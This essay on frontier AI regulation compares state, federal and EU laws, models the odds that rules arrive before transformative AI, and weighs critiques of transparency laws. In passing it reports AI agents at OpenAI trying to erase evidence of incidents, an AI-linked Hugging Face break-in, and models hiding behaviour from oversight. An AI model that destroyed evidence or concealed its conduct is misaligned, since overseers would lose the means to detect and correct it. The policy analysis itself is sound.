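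### From first bill to first penalty

| Law | Outcome | Main duties begin | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never | None |
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Annual state reports on incidents from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Independent audits from 2028 |
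| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026 |

California took almost 23 months to get a frontier AI law into force, counting from February 2024, when Wiener introduced SB 1047. He introduced his second attempt, SB 53, in January 2025, and it was in force less than twelve months later. A failed first attempt can be enough to make drafting the slowest stage.

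The EU took much longer to pass its AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than three years before it became law. ChatGPT came out in the meantime, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal lacked.

Legislators then usually give companies time to prepare. California allowed three months and New York about a year. The EU gave developers of general-purpose models a year before their duties began, and the Commission had to wait another year before it could fine them.

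SB 53 could start so soon because it lets companies set their own thresholds, so no agency had to write a safety standard first. A stricter law usually needs that step. Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, surveys the pending federal proposals in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026). In one, Senator Mark Kelly would give federal agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each level. That deadline is ambitious, given that the EU's Code of Practice was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July. Kornbluh would add default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline, as Congress once did for hazardous waste.

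None of these deadlines starts until Congress passes a bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. They introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees the same day. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

An agency also needs qualified staff. Kornbluh puts CAISI's budget at about $10 million a year, so IFP's minimum of $84 million would expand it roughly eightfold, and CAISI would have to compete with frontier companies for the people it wants to hire. The first enforcement action then takes more time. After the Hugging Face break-in, Bonta took ten weeks to issue a subpoena and almost seven more to sue, even under existing law.

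### The odds that a rule arrives in time

A simple calculation shows how much these delays matter. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving in every year that it hasn't arrived yet. The probability that a rule starts to work before arrival is then

exp(−delay × ln 2 / median)

where "delay" is the number of years until the rule works and "median" is the number of years within which arrival is as likely as not. With a median of two years, the chance that AI has still not arrived halves every two years.

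| Delay before the rule works | Median of two years | Median of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 3.5 years | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 5.3 years | 0.16 | 0.69 |

Illinois allowed about 1.5 years between signing SB 315 and the first audits. The EU took 5.3 years to get from the Commission's proposal to its enforcement powers. A government that legislates in two steps could easily take 3.5 years: a year to get a transparency law into force, another year to collect reports, and a year and a half to turn what it learned into a binding rule.

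A two-year median is not an extreme assumption by the standards of November 2026. Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance within a year would give a median of 1.7 years if the yearly chance stayed constant. Cutting the delay from 3.5 years to 1.5 raises the chance that a law works in time by about 30 percentage points on a two-year median, but by only about 12 points on a ten-year median. In the ten-year case, a legislature might reasonably prefer to spend those two years writing a better rule.

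The chance of arrival may not be constant. If AI is speeding up its own development, the chance is low at first and then climbs. Suppose transformative AI is certain to arrive between one and three years from now, and is equally likely to arrive at any point in that period. The 1.5-year rule would then be in time with probability 0.75, and the 3.5-year rule would always be too late. How a forecast spreads the probability over time can therefore matter as much as its median.

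The formula also treats delay and arrival as unrelated, although a frightening advance in AI could make a legislature act faster, and a strong enough rule could postpone arrival. A law that took effect only a day before arrival would also be of little use. A rule that changes how companies train models has to take effect at least one training run before arrival, while a plan for distributing vaccines could still save lives afterwards.

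### Brundage's deadline

Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of frontier AI. In late 2024 he wrote that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025, if not earlier, because AI that outperforms humans in nearly every cognitive domain would almost certainly arrive within a few years. The deadline passed, and in early 2026 he argued in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that policymakers could now hope at best to remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that an earlier start would have allowed.

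He uses "triage" to mean giving up on some worthwhile goals. He would concentrate on the worst outcomes, such as an engineered pandemic, a takeover by AI or a lasting global dictatorship, and accept that society will handle addiction to chatbots and the disruption of schools and jobs less well than it could have. Auditing, for example, needs triage because there are too few qualified auditors to examine hundreds of companies for every kind of risk. He thinks there might have been enough by late 2026 if governments had created demand for audits in 2025. As it is, he wants auditors to cover a narrow set of risks at the top few dozen developers or fewer. He isn't confident that anyone will get even the seventh most capable company under control, though he agrees that the 70th could soon be dangerous too.

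He has little patience with the view, common among policy people in Washington, that Congress is broken and nothing happens in an election year. He thinks this view is self-fulfilling. He hoped for a federal compromise before the November 2026 elections, but at the end of that month Kornbluh was still describing proposals.

Brundage's triage argument is stronger than his deadline. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so no single day separates acting in time from acting too late. If the median estimate for its arrival is two years away, each month of delay lowers the chance of acting in time by about 3%. Because that loss is steady, a government has as much reason to hurry in 2027 as it had in 2025. The loss also favours triage, which means doing the most important things first. One drawback, which Brundage doesn't dwell on, is that a legislature that rushes a narrow law through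 may struggle to get members to vote on AI again a year later.

### How quickly governments moved in the summer of 2026

The usual reply is that legislatures act quickly when something frightens them. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If AI caused a comparable shock, the ordinary timetable would be a poor guide to how long legislation would take.

The break-in at Hugging Face was a small test of this idea. Within a month of announcing it on 21 July 2026, OpenAI had answered legislators' questions and asked California for tighter rules, which is fast for a subject this technical. The FRONTIER Act appeared two days after the announcement, too soon to be a response, so the six members of both parties behind it must have been working on it for some time. The Act is better evidence that it helps to have a draft ready when a shock comes.

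Binding rules came more slowly. In September the White House obtained an accord with the industry, but Kornbluh reports that it was only "morally binding". Almost four months after the announcement, Newsom's office was still describing next steps. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so most of the work will fall to his successor. Nobody died in the break-in, and a worse incident would presumably have produced a faster reaction, but waiting for one means accepting the harm it causes. Chan and colleagues add that events would outpace normal policymaking once AI is rapidly improving itself. They want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

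California could still move faster than it has. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, after the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake human AI researchers. An urgency statute takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

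## What is the case that transparency and reporting protect too little?

Critics argue that SB 53 and similar laws would protect people too little even if they took effect years before transformative AI. Most of these critics want to keep the laws and add to them, though a few think a weak law can make matters worse.

### Nobody gains the power to stop a model

Even if a company discovers that a model it has already released poses a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 does not require it to reduce that risk, and the state cannot intervene. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, raised this objection in a November 2025 memo against using the law as a federal standard. The company may not lie about the danger and must follow its own framework, but that framework may let it keep offering the model. The vetoed SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that failed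 defined safety tests. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a critique from January 2026, attributes the omission of that ban from SB 53 to politics rather than technical difficulty.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, goes much further, because it thinks that building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. By contrast, they call a "light-touch" future, in which private companies carry on with little government intervention, "extremely unsafe" and rate its risks of misuse and loss of control as high. These ratings are their own judgement, and many researchers reject the premise that extinction is the default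 outcome. But even someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% could want a government to be able to halt dangerous AI development.

The best reply to the critics is that the federal government can already block a model without any AI law. In June 2026, the Trump administration was worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable 5 and used export controls to forbid the company to give foreign nationals access. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that this amounted to an order to withdraw the model from the public altogether.

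This is only a partial reply. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the problem apparently took officials by surprise, that they relied on powers not designed for AI, and that the company got no due process. Export controls also seem poorly suited to a model that only a company's own staff can use. A government that has to improvise can still act, but it may act late or against the wrong model.

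### Reports come after the harm

Aviation regulators can learn from crashes because even a terrible crash leaves plenty of people to make later planes safer. If an AI system caused the kind of disaster MIRI expects, nobody would survive to learn from it. Even a lesser catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, could do most of its damage before a 15-day reporting deadline passed.

Learning from incidents can still work if smaller failures come first and someone reports them. To see how much the reporting rule matters, suppose that one serious failure in twenty is irreversible, and that developers report a share q of the others. The chance that the government gets at least one report before the first irreversible failure is then

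0.95q / (0.05 + 0.95q)

Suppose one in twenty AI failures is unrecoverable. If developers report every recoverable failure, there is a 95% chance that a government receives at least one report before the first unrecoverable failure. The chance falls to 66% if they report one in ten recoverable failures, and to 28% if they report one in fifty. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and the true proportion would probably rise as models became more capable. But the example shows that a narrow definition of "incident" can remove most of the warning a government might have had.

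California's SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), late amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. In 2026, smaller failures did come before a larger one. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a wave of incidents at OpenAI that began in May and culminated in the July attack on Hugging Face. As far as California officials have said, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of them.

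Extending the duty to near misses, much as OpenAI has proposed, would help a lot, but European experience suggests a broader duty alone is not enough. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The company also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian Medicare breach. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may partly explain this.

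A report is also of limited use if the evidence is gone. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the three state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. This matters more for AI than for most products because an AI system can try to erase the evidence itself, as the agents at OpenAI did. A duty to preserve logs would fix part of the problem cheaply. It would help less if a model hid its behaviour so well that nobody noticed an incident, which is the case that worries MIRI most.

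### The most capable models stay inside the company

Carson (2026) argues in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* that the most capable and dangerous models are those that companies are still training and testing. The public first sees a model when the company chooses to release it, and by then the company may have used it for months to write code, run experiments and help build its successor.

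SB 53 reflects the older assumption that the danger starts with release. A developer must publish a report on a model when it deploys it, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party, so a model that never leaves the company needs no public report. An earlier version of the bill would also have made companies publish risk assessments for internal models, but amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries for the California Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict access to staff with a specific need to see them.

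A frontier training run can take about three months, the usual gap between summaries, so a company could start and finish a run before the next summary is due. That delay matters little if AI improves gradually over decades, but a great deal if the dangerous period is the year and a half in which, on the faster projections, automated research speeds up progress tenfold.

Companies have answered this criticism partly by giving outsiders access. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI, and in September 2026 Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace shows how much outsiders can learn this way. Carson welcomes the access but objects that it depends on the company. OpenAI decided when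 the investigation would happen and what it would cover, and a company under pressure could refuse access next time.

Carson wants Congress to require three things:

- reports of serious incidents during internal training and testing, with the logs preserved
- guaranteed access for independent auditors, working with government examiners
- binding standards for high-risk internal evaluations

The first two are transparency measures, so this criticism mostly supports better transparency laws. A legislature could address much of it without giving any official the power to block a model.

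### Companies write their own standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a safety framework. A large developer could comply with the law while publishing a document that says, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks".

According to Bullock, xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in cursory and general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. xAI discloses this little even though its founder, Elon Musk, has often warned in public that superintelligence could threaten human existence.

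Stanford Law School similarly objects that companies have to describe what they do but not prove that it works. Its critique scores SB 53 against four principles from a larger framework for AI oversight and gives it an average of 1.75 out of 5. A companion paper, *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), uses ten principles and finds only partial or vague alignment with them. These scores are not very informative, because the law gets its lowest mark, 1 out of 5, for how developers handle training data, which SB 53 never tried to regulate. The law's omissions are better evidence. It does not define an adequate risk assessment, specify which tests a company must run, or require any particular response if a model fails them.

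After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar for recommendations, which SB 53 was meant to follow. The group warned in its report that "transparency alone is insufficient", giving the example of tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding even though the evidence was available. It called for independent verification. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement.

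California has since partly restored the idea. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. As Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports, SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not audit compliance with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

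Audits would address the complaint that nobody checks, but they come late. The registry is due about 2.3 years after Newsom signed the law. If the median arrival time for transformative AI is two years after the signing, and its chance of arriving is the same in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, the registry has about a 45% chance of opening before transformative AI arrives. With a ten-year median, the chance is about 85%.

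Auditors can also be too lenient. The Illinois law lets companies choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but gives no state agency explicit power to write rules defining that phrase. Bullock thinks federal rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and licensing could solve the problem.

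Even an honest auditor who checks only whether a company kept its promises will pass a company that promised very little. The federal FRONTIER Act would address this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and having independent verifiers judge the largest developers' precautions. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. SB 53 has no such standard, but this one is lenient. A model expected to cure several major diseases could pass while carrying a risk of disaster that no aviation regulator would accept.

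### Governments lack the staff to respond

Even a prompt and honest report achieves little if the government lacks the staff to act on it. Stanford Law School warns of a bottleneck in California's enforcement. Injured people cannot sue under SB 53, so enforcement depends on the attorney general's office, which also handles consumer protection, antitrust, environmental law and civil rights. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the absence of new liability for harms as one way the bill struck a balance.

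Bullock argues that the federal government has to start building expertise before knowing whether it will need it. He thinks serious intervention may become necessary within ten years, and possibly within two. In his view, only the federal government has the resources and constitutional authority to handle a problem of this size, and it can't build the necessary expertise in days or even months. He cites the Fable 5 order as evidence that it started too late.

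This criticism is strong against transparency laws on their own but weak against low-regret packages, because most of those packages include measures meant to build this expertise. IFP's $84 million for CAISI would do so. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft from June 2026 that its sponsors later developed into the FRONTIER Act, would also have done so by authorising $100 million a year, about ten times CAISI's budget. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues more generally that law should create the machinery for producing and applying rules as well as the rules themselves. One of its examples is a register of frontier models, which would give officials a list of existing models before they had to decide what to restrict.

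Even a well-funded, well-staffed office may do little if the secretary above it isn't interested. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department would run the scheme, has generally been sceptical about AI safety. Bullock would create the office anyway, so that the legal authority exists if a later shock changes the secretary's mind.

### A weak law can displace a stronger one

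A low-regret law could be more regrettable than it looks. Legislators who have passed one AI law may feel that they have dealt with the subject. A weak law can also become the template for others, and a federal law can override stronger state laws.

New York's RAISE Act gives some support to the worry about templates. The legislature passed a version that required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Hochul then signed the Act with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, which has no rule against such releases.

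California's history is mostly evidence against the idea that weaker laws displace stronger ones. The stronger bill, SB 1047, had already failed, so SB 53 did not displace it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators had moved towards transparency and away from liability partly because of the fight over SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying then weakened SB 53 too. Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough", and within a year he had signed the two audit laws. Illinois also went beyond SB 53. A Lawfare essay defending SB 1047 and the RAISE Act warned that if such laws fail, the likely result is worse law or none, and events since 2024 have mostly borne this out. These events don't prove that SB 53 helped, though, because alarm over new models and the Hugging Face attack might have led to stronger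 laws without it.

Federal preemption is a more concrete danger. The June draft would have stopped states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but still judged it "net-negative", because it might lock in rules written for the models of 2026 while risks kept growing. He expected states to pass laws from 2027 to 2029 that had been politically impossible before, and the draft would have blocked many of them. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

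Whether a three-year ban on state laws is effectively temporary depends on the forecast for transformative AI. If the median arrival time is two years, there is about a 65% chance that transformative AI arrives before the ban ends. If the median is ten years, the chance is about 19%.

The FRONTIER Act of July narrowed the clause. Section 9 forbids states to impose new substantive obligations on AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would keep their generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors and rules on how people use AI. Bullock had said that replacing state rules on these subjects with federal ones would be a very reasonable compromise, and the new clause comes close to that.

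| | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Content of safety frameworks | The company largely decides | The company decides, subject to federal minimum requirements |
| Loss of control that injures nobody | Not reportable on that ground under SB 53 | Apparently reportable |
| Independent audits | Required in Illinois from 2028 | Annual for all large developers |
| Largest fine for breaking transparency rules | $1 million per violation in California | $1 million per violation per day |
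| Who could tighten the rules later | Any state legislature | Congress, and the Commerce Department within limits |

The federal bill is stronger in most respects than the state laws it would displace, and it would create an emergency power to restrict models, which no state has. But its rules would be harder to update, as the last row shows. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that many states pass hundreds of substantive bills a year, while Congress can take years to update a law even when most members agree on the change. The group wanted any federal law to let an agency decide which models and incidents to cover. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the thresholds for coverage, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If a smaller, more efficient model became dangerous, Congress would probably have to change the law to cover it. Section 9 would also seem to stop California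 from adopting the wider definition of an incident that OpenAI has requested.

The bill's sponsors reply that developers need one national standard. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the Act would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. This argument would be stronger if the state laws differed more. Bullock finds the transparency provisions of the three state laws substantially identical, so a company that complies with one has done most of the work of complying with the others. Conflicting rules would become a more serious problem if states later responded to new dangers in incompatible ways.

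Congress could set a national standard and still leave room for the states. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank, points to the Clean Air Act, under which federal standards set a baseline and states may adopt stronger protection. A similar clause would keep the FRONTIER Act's gains while letting California go further, though it would give up the uniformity that the Act's Republican sponsors want. Congress has shown some support for protecting state powers. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opportunity, if not a moral duty, to protect their citizens.

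### Do transparency laws reassure people too much?

Most critics would not repeal anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step, and Stanford Law School calls it "a start, but not the destination". Some supporters of a pause are more enthusiastic. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for one, yet its head of US policy applauded Newsom for signing "this vital legislation" (Kleinman, 2025, *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*). Barnett and Scher are more reserved. They list what kinds of transparency governments should have as an open research question, among the light interventions that might improve matters or make it easier to build an off switch. But a government with an off switch would have to monitor AI development to enforce a halt, so even MIRI's preferred policy needs a good deal of transparency.

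A harsher view is that these laws do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Stanford Law School argues that rules like SB 53's could not have stopped the Chernobyl disaster, but would have given people "an appearance of regulatory oversight". *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies can use safety practices such as evaluations to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Companies seemed comfortable with modest rules at the time. A forum post, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), judged Anthropic's proposals better for safety than its competitors', but complained that they favoured transparency and testing capacity over "real regulation".

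These are plausible accounts of how reassurance could work, but they don't measure whether it happens. A direct test would be to tell some voters or legislators about SB 53, tell others nothing, and ask both groups whether they support licensing. The indirect evidence from 2026 is mostly against the charge. California strengthened its rules a year after passing SB 53. White House officials, who had spent months trying to override state safety laws, considered compulsory licensing after seeing what Anthropic's Mythos could do. Amodei endorsed compulsory testing, and OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements on the day Newsom signed the audit laws.

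All of this happened in a year of alarming news, when people would have been hardest to reassure. The effect could be much larger in a quiet year, when companies publish their frameworks on time, Cal OES has no incidents to report, and a legislator has to decide whether an AI bill is worth pursuing.

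## What is the case for starting with transparency?

Most defenders of transparency laws agree that disclosure alone won't make AI safe. They want governments to gather information, hire people who can interpret it, and write binding rules once they know which ones would help. That could be a good plan even if every criticism of SB 53 is correct, provided the rules arrive in time.

### Radical optionality

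Winter and Bullock (2026), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, develop this view most fully in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now while building the ability to regulate it competently later. They call the strategy radical because of how much they would spend on it. They think a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would still be worth the money if it had a 5% chance of helping society through a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. They are much less willing to slow innovation than to spend money.

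Their argument has four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI could really arrive within the next ten years.
2. Nobody can say with much confidence what it will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such military uses will need some government oversight sooner or later.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

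In a web preview of the essay, Winter and Bullock listed a fifth claim, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published version omits it, which makes the argument stronger, because someone who expects AI to do more harm than good can still accept the other four.

Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for people who would leave AI to the market. They think overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution from other fuels. But nobody would let private buyers acquire nuclear weapons freely, and transformative AI might have comparable military value. They suspect that people who want no new rules don't expect AI to become that powerful. They also warn that an unprepared government could regulate hastily and badly once it saw what was coming, which would hurt AI companies too.

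Winter and Bullock also reject the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form forbids a risky activity until someone proves it safe. Nobody could prove that about transformative AI, so the principle would amount to a ban, and it ignores the harm a ban can do. Some scholars reply that even a small chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that research would continue in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. This is a good reason not to assume that restriction is the safe choice, but it doesn't show that restricting AI is about as dangerous as developing it. On that question they rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm.

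Winter and Bullock also object, more practically, that governments predict technology badly. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to regulate home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of the law obsolete. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and the final training run for the model it was built on had apparently cost less than $6 million. But this example supports flexible rules more than waiting. Winter and Bullock themselves propose letting an agency decide which models a law covers, and earlier drafts of SB 1047 did roughly that.

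For the time being, they recommend:

- reports to a federal agency, and publication of whatever isn't sensitive, with independent audits to follow
- protection for whistleblowers who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law
- secure channels for sharing information between agencies and with allied governments
- legal definitions that an agency can update
- testing of models by government and by independent organisations
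- voluntary security standards, which the government could make a condition of federal contracts
- better pay and faster hiring, perhaps with a reserve of private-sector experts for emergencies
- no federal ban on state AI laws until a federal rule replaces them

Most of these measures would place very little burden on companies. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months.

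Winter and Bullock want governments to start now because they assume long lead times, but critics of low-regret packages can use the same assumption. A government that needs years to hire experts and set up secure testing also needs time to turn the findings into rules. Suppose hiring and setup take three years and writing the rules takes another year and a half. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant and the median arrival time is two years, the government has about a 21% chance of finishing both jobs before transformative AI arrives. If it does both at once and finishes in three years, the chance is 35%. With a median of ten years, the chances are 73% and 81%, and a government might reasonably accept the lower chance in exchange for better-informed rules.

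Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough, and that substantive regulation could become necessary if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) concedes that people who are confident in restrictive regulation will think the strategy doesn't go far enough, though he expects them to prefer it to the status quo. A reader commented that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option to regulate. Winter and Bullock admit that people may disagree about when that moment has come, and they offer no test for recognising it.

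### Collecting evidence for later rules

The experts Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047 reached a similar view. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended policies that generate evidence, and described transparency as "an instrumental, rather than terminal, goal". If officials know what precautions companies take, they can judge whether the remaining risk calls for further rules. They can also direct their few investigators to the companies that most need attention. Incident reports add information about what goes wrong after release, which even a careful developer can't fully predict.

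Very little of this information was public at the time. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they disclose, gave them an average of 31% for disclosure about their efforts to reduce risk and 15% for disclosure about their models' effects on society. Bommasani and colleagues inferred that governments could require much more disclosure with little burden, since companies already hold most of the information.

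They also took seriously the danger of "transparency washing", in which disclosure substitutes for change. One of their remedies was a concrete plan to analyse the disclosures and base later decisions on them. SB 53 is weak here because it doesn't specify what finding should lead to a stricter rule.

Some opponents of regulation wanted evidence of harm before governments did anything new. In August 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and several other Californian members of Congress told Newsom that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this order is backwards for a large class of rules. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning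 an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. A lack of evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

Casper and colleagues don't expect the evidence to turn up without such rules. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down a product's dangers, because an opposing lawyer could later show the document to a jury. A legal duty to keep records would counter that incentive. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth, and the earlier successes helped engineers discount the warnings.

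Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, and several go beyond SB 53. Developers would register their most advanced systems with the government, report how much computing power they use and document how to shut a system down. Courts could compare a company's precautions with those of its competitors. Casper and colleagues answer the objection that such rules lead to heavier ones by saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information.

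This is a convincing argument for passing process rules immediately. But like Winter and Bullock's, it leaves open how much evidence would justify moving on to substantive rules, so a legislature could keep finding reasons to gather more.

### Dario Amodei's change of mind

Amodei's June 2026 essay offers a test of this sequence, because he describes having followed it. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might eventually help someone make biological weapons or might itself misbehave disastrously, but it was less sure what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. It therefore supported transparency laws in 2025, expecting the evidence they produced to help legislators write precise rules later. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here" and it was time for binding regulation, including a government power to block models.

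His main reason for waiting came from Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He writes that if the company commits to a rigid list of requirements for future models, 95% of its compliance effort may well go to requirements that hardly matter, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A legislature would find it much harder to correct a law than a company would to rewrite its own policy.

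Amodei gives no breakdown of the 95%, but the problem is believable, and he says Anthropic has run into it several times. However, rigid lists have this problem no matter when they are written. A list from 2026 might fit the models of 2028 no better than a list from 2024 fitted those of 2026. The argument is weaker against giving a competent agency the power to test models and update the tests.

The risks were also easier to name in 2025 than Amodei's account suggests. According to Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had reached "medium" risk in weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and models' ability to operate without human oversight. These roughly match three of the four areas in which Amodei now wants compulsory tests; the fourth is automated R&D. He could fairly answer that naming a danger is much easier than testing for it, and that a law passed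 in 2025 might have required bad tests.

The evidence that changed his mind did not come from a transparency law. The most important part was the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which he knew about as chief executive of Anthropic, the company that built it. The public learned of the model by accident, when Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had left descriptions of it, including a draft blog post that warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks, in a publicly accessible data store. SB 53 had been in force for almost three months by then, but California's first annual summary of incidents was not due until 2027.

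Disclosure did contribute something, because SB 53's release reports guaranteed some public information about any new frontier model that a company deployed. But the leading companies were already publishing reports of this kind, so the law mainly made it harder for them to stop. When Bommasani and colleagues described how the evidence of danger had grown since the SB 1047 veto, they relied heavily on documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published before SB 53 existed.

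In this case, people discovered the danger by building a model and testing what it could do. That is a reason to spend on government testers, who could make such discoveries themselves, rather than rely on disclosure duties, through which officials mostly learn what a company has chosen to write down.

Amodei also worries that policymakers' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. Yet he would follow much the same sequence again. He expects that the most powerful systems may "perhaps relatively soon" resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and may then need stricter rules than he now proposes. He doesn't want to write those rules yet, but he would lay the foundations for a faster response. If progress keeps accelerating, a government that is again a year late will be further behind than it was the first time.

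### Why some AI researchers prefer transparency to red lines

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked AI researchers about this choice. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

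The interviewers asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if AI crosses them, and opinion was split. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without being asked about it directly. Field and colleagues also report that almost all participants favoured transparency-based measures. The two findings are compatible because a researcher can want transparency without seeing it as a replacement for red lines.

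The sceptics argued that a precise threshold, such as a score on a particular test, tends to become a poor measure of the danger it is supposed to represent, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. One researcher at a frontier company expected that checking compliance would be "a nightmare". The sceptics also worried about timing, since a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. Another frontier researcher thought that AI might pass a milestone like automating research without much happening, which would make the threshold look silly.

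Reporting laws are also hard to define, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, but their mistakes do less harm. The result is lost information, whereas a badly drawn red line can halt valuable research or allow a dangerous project to continue with apparent approval.

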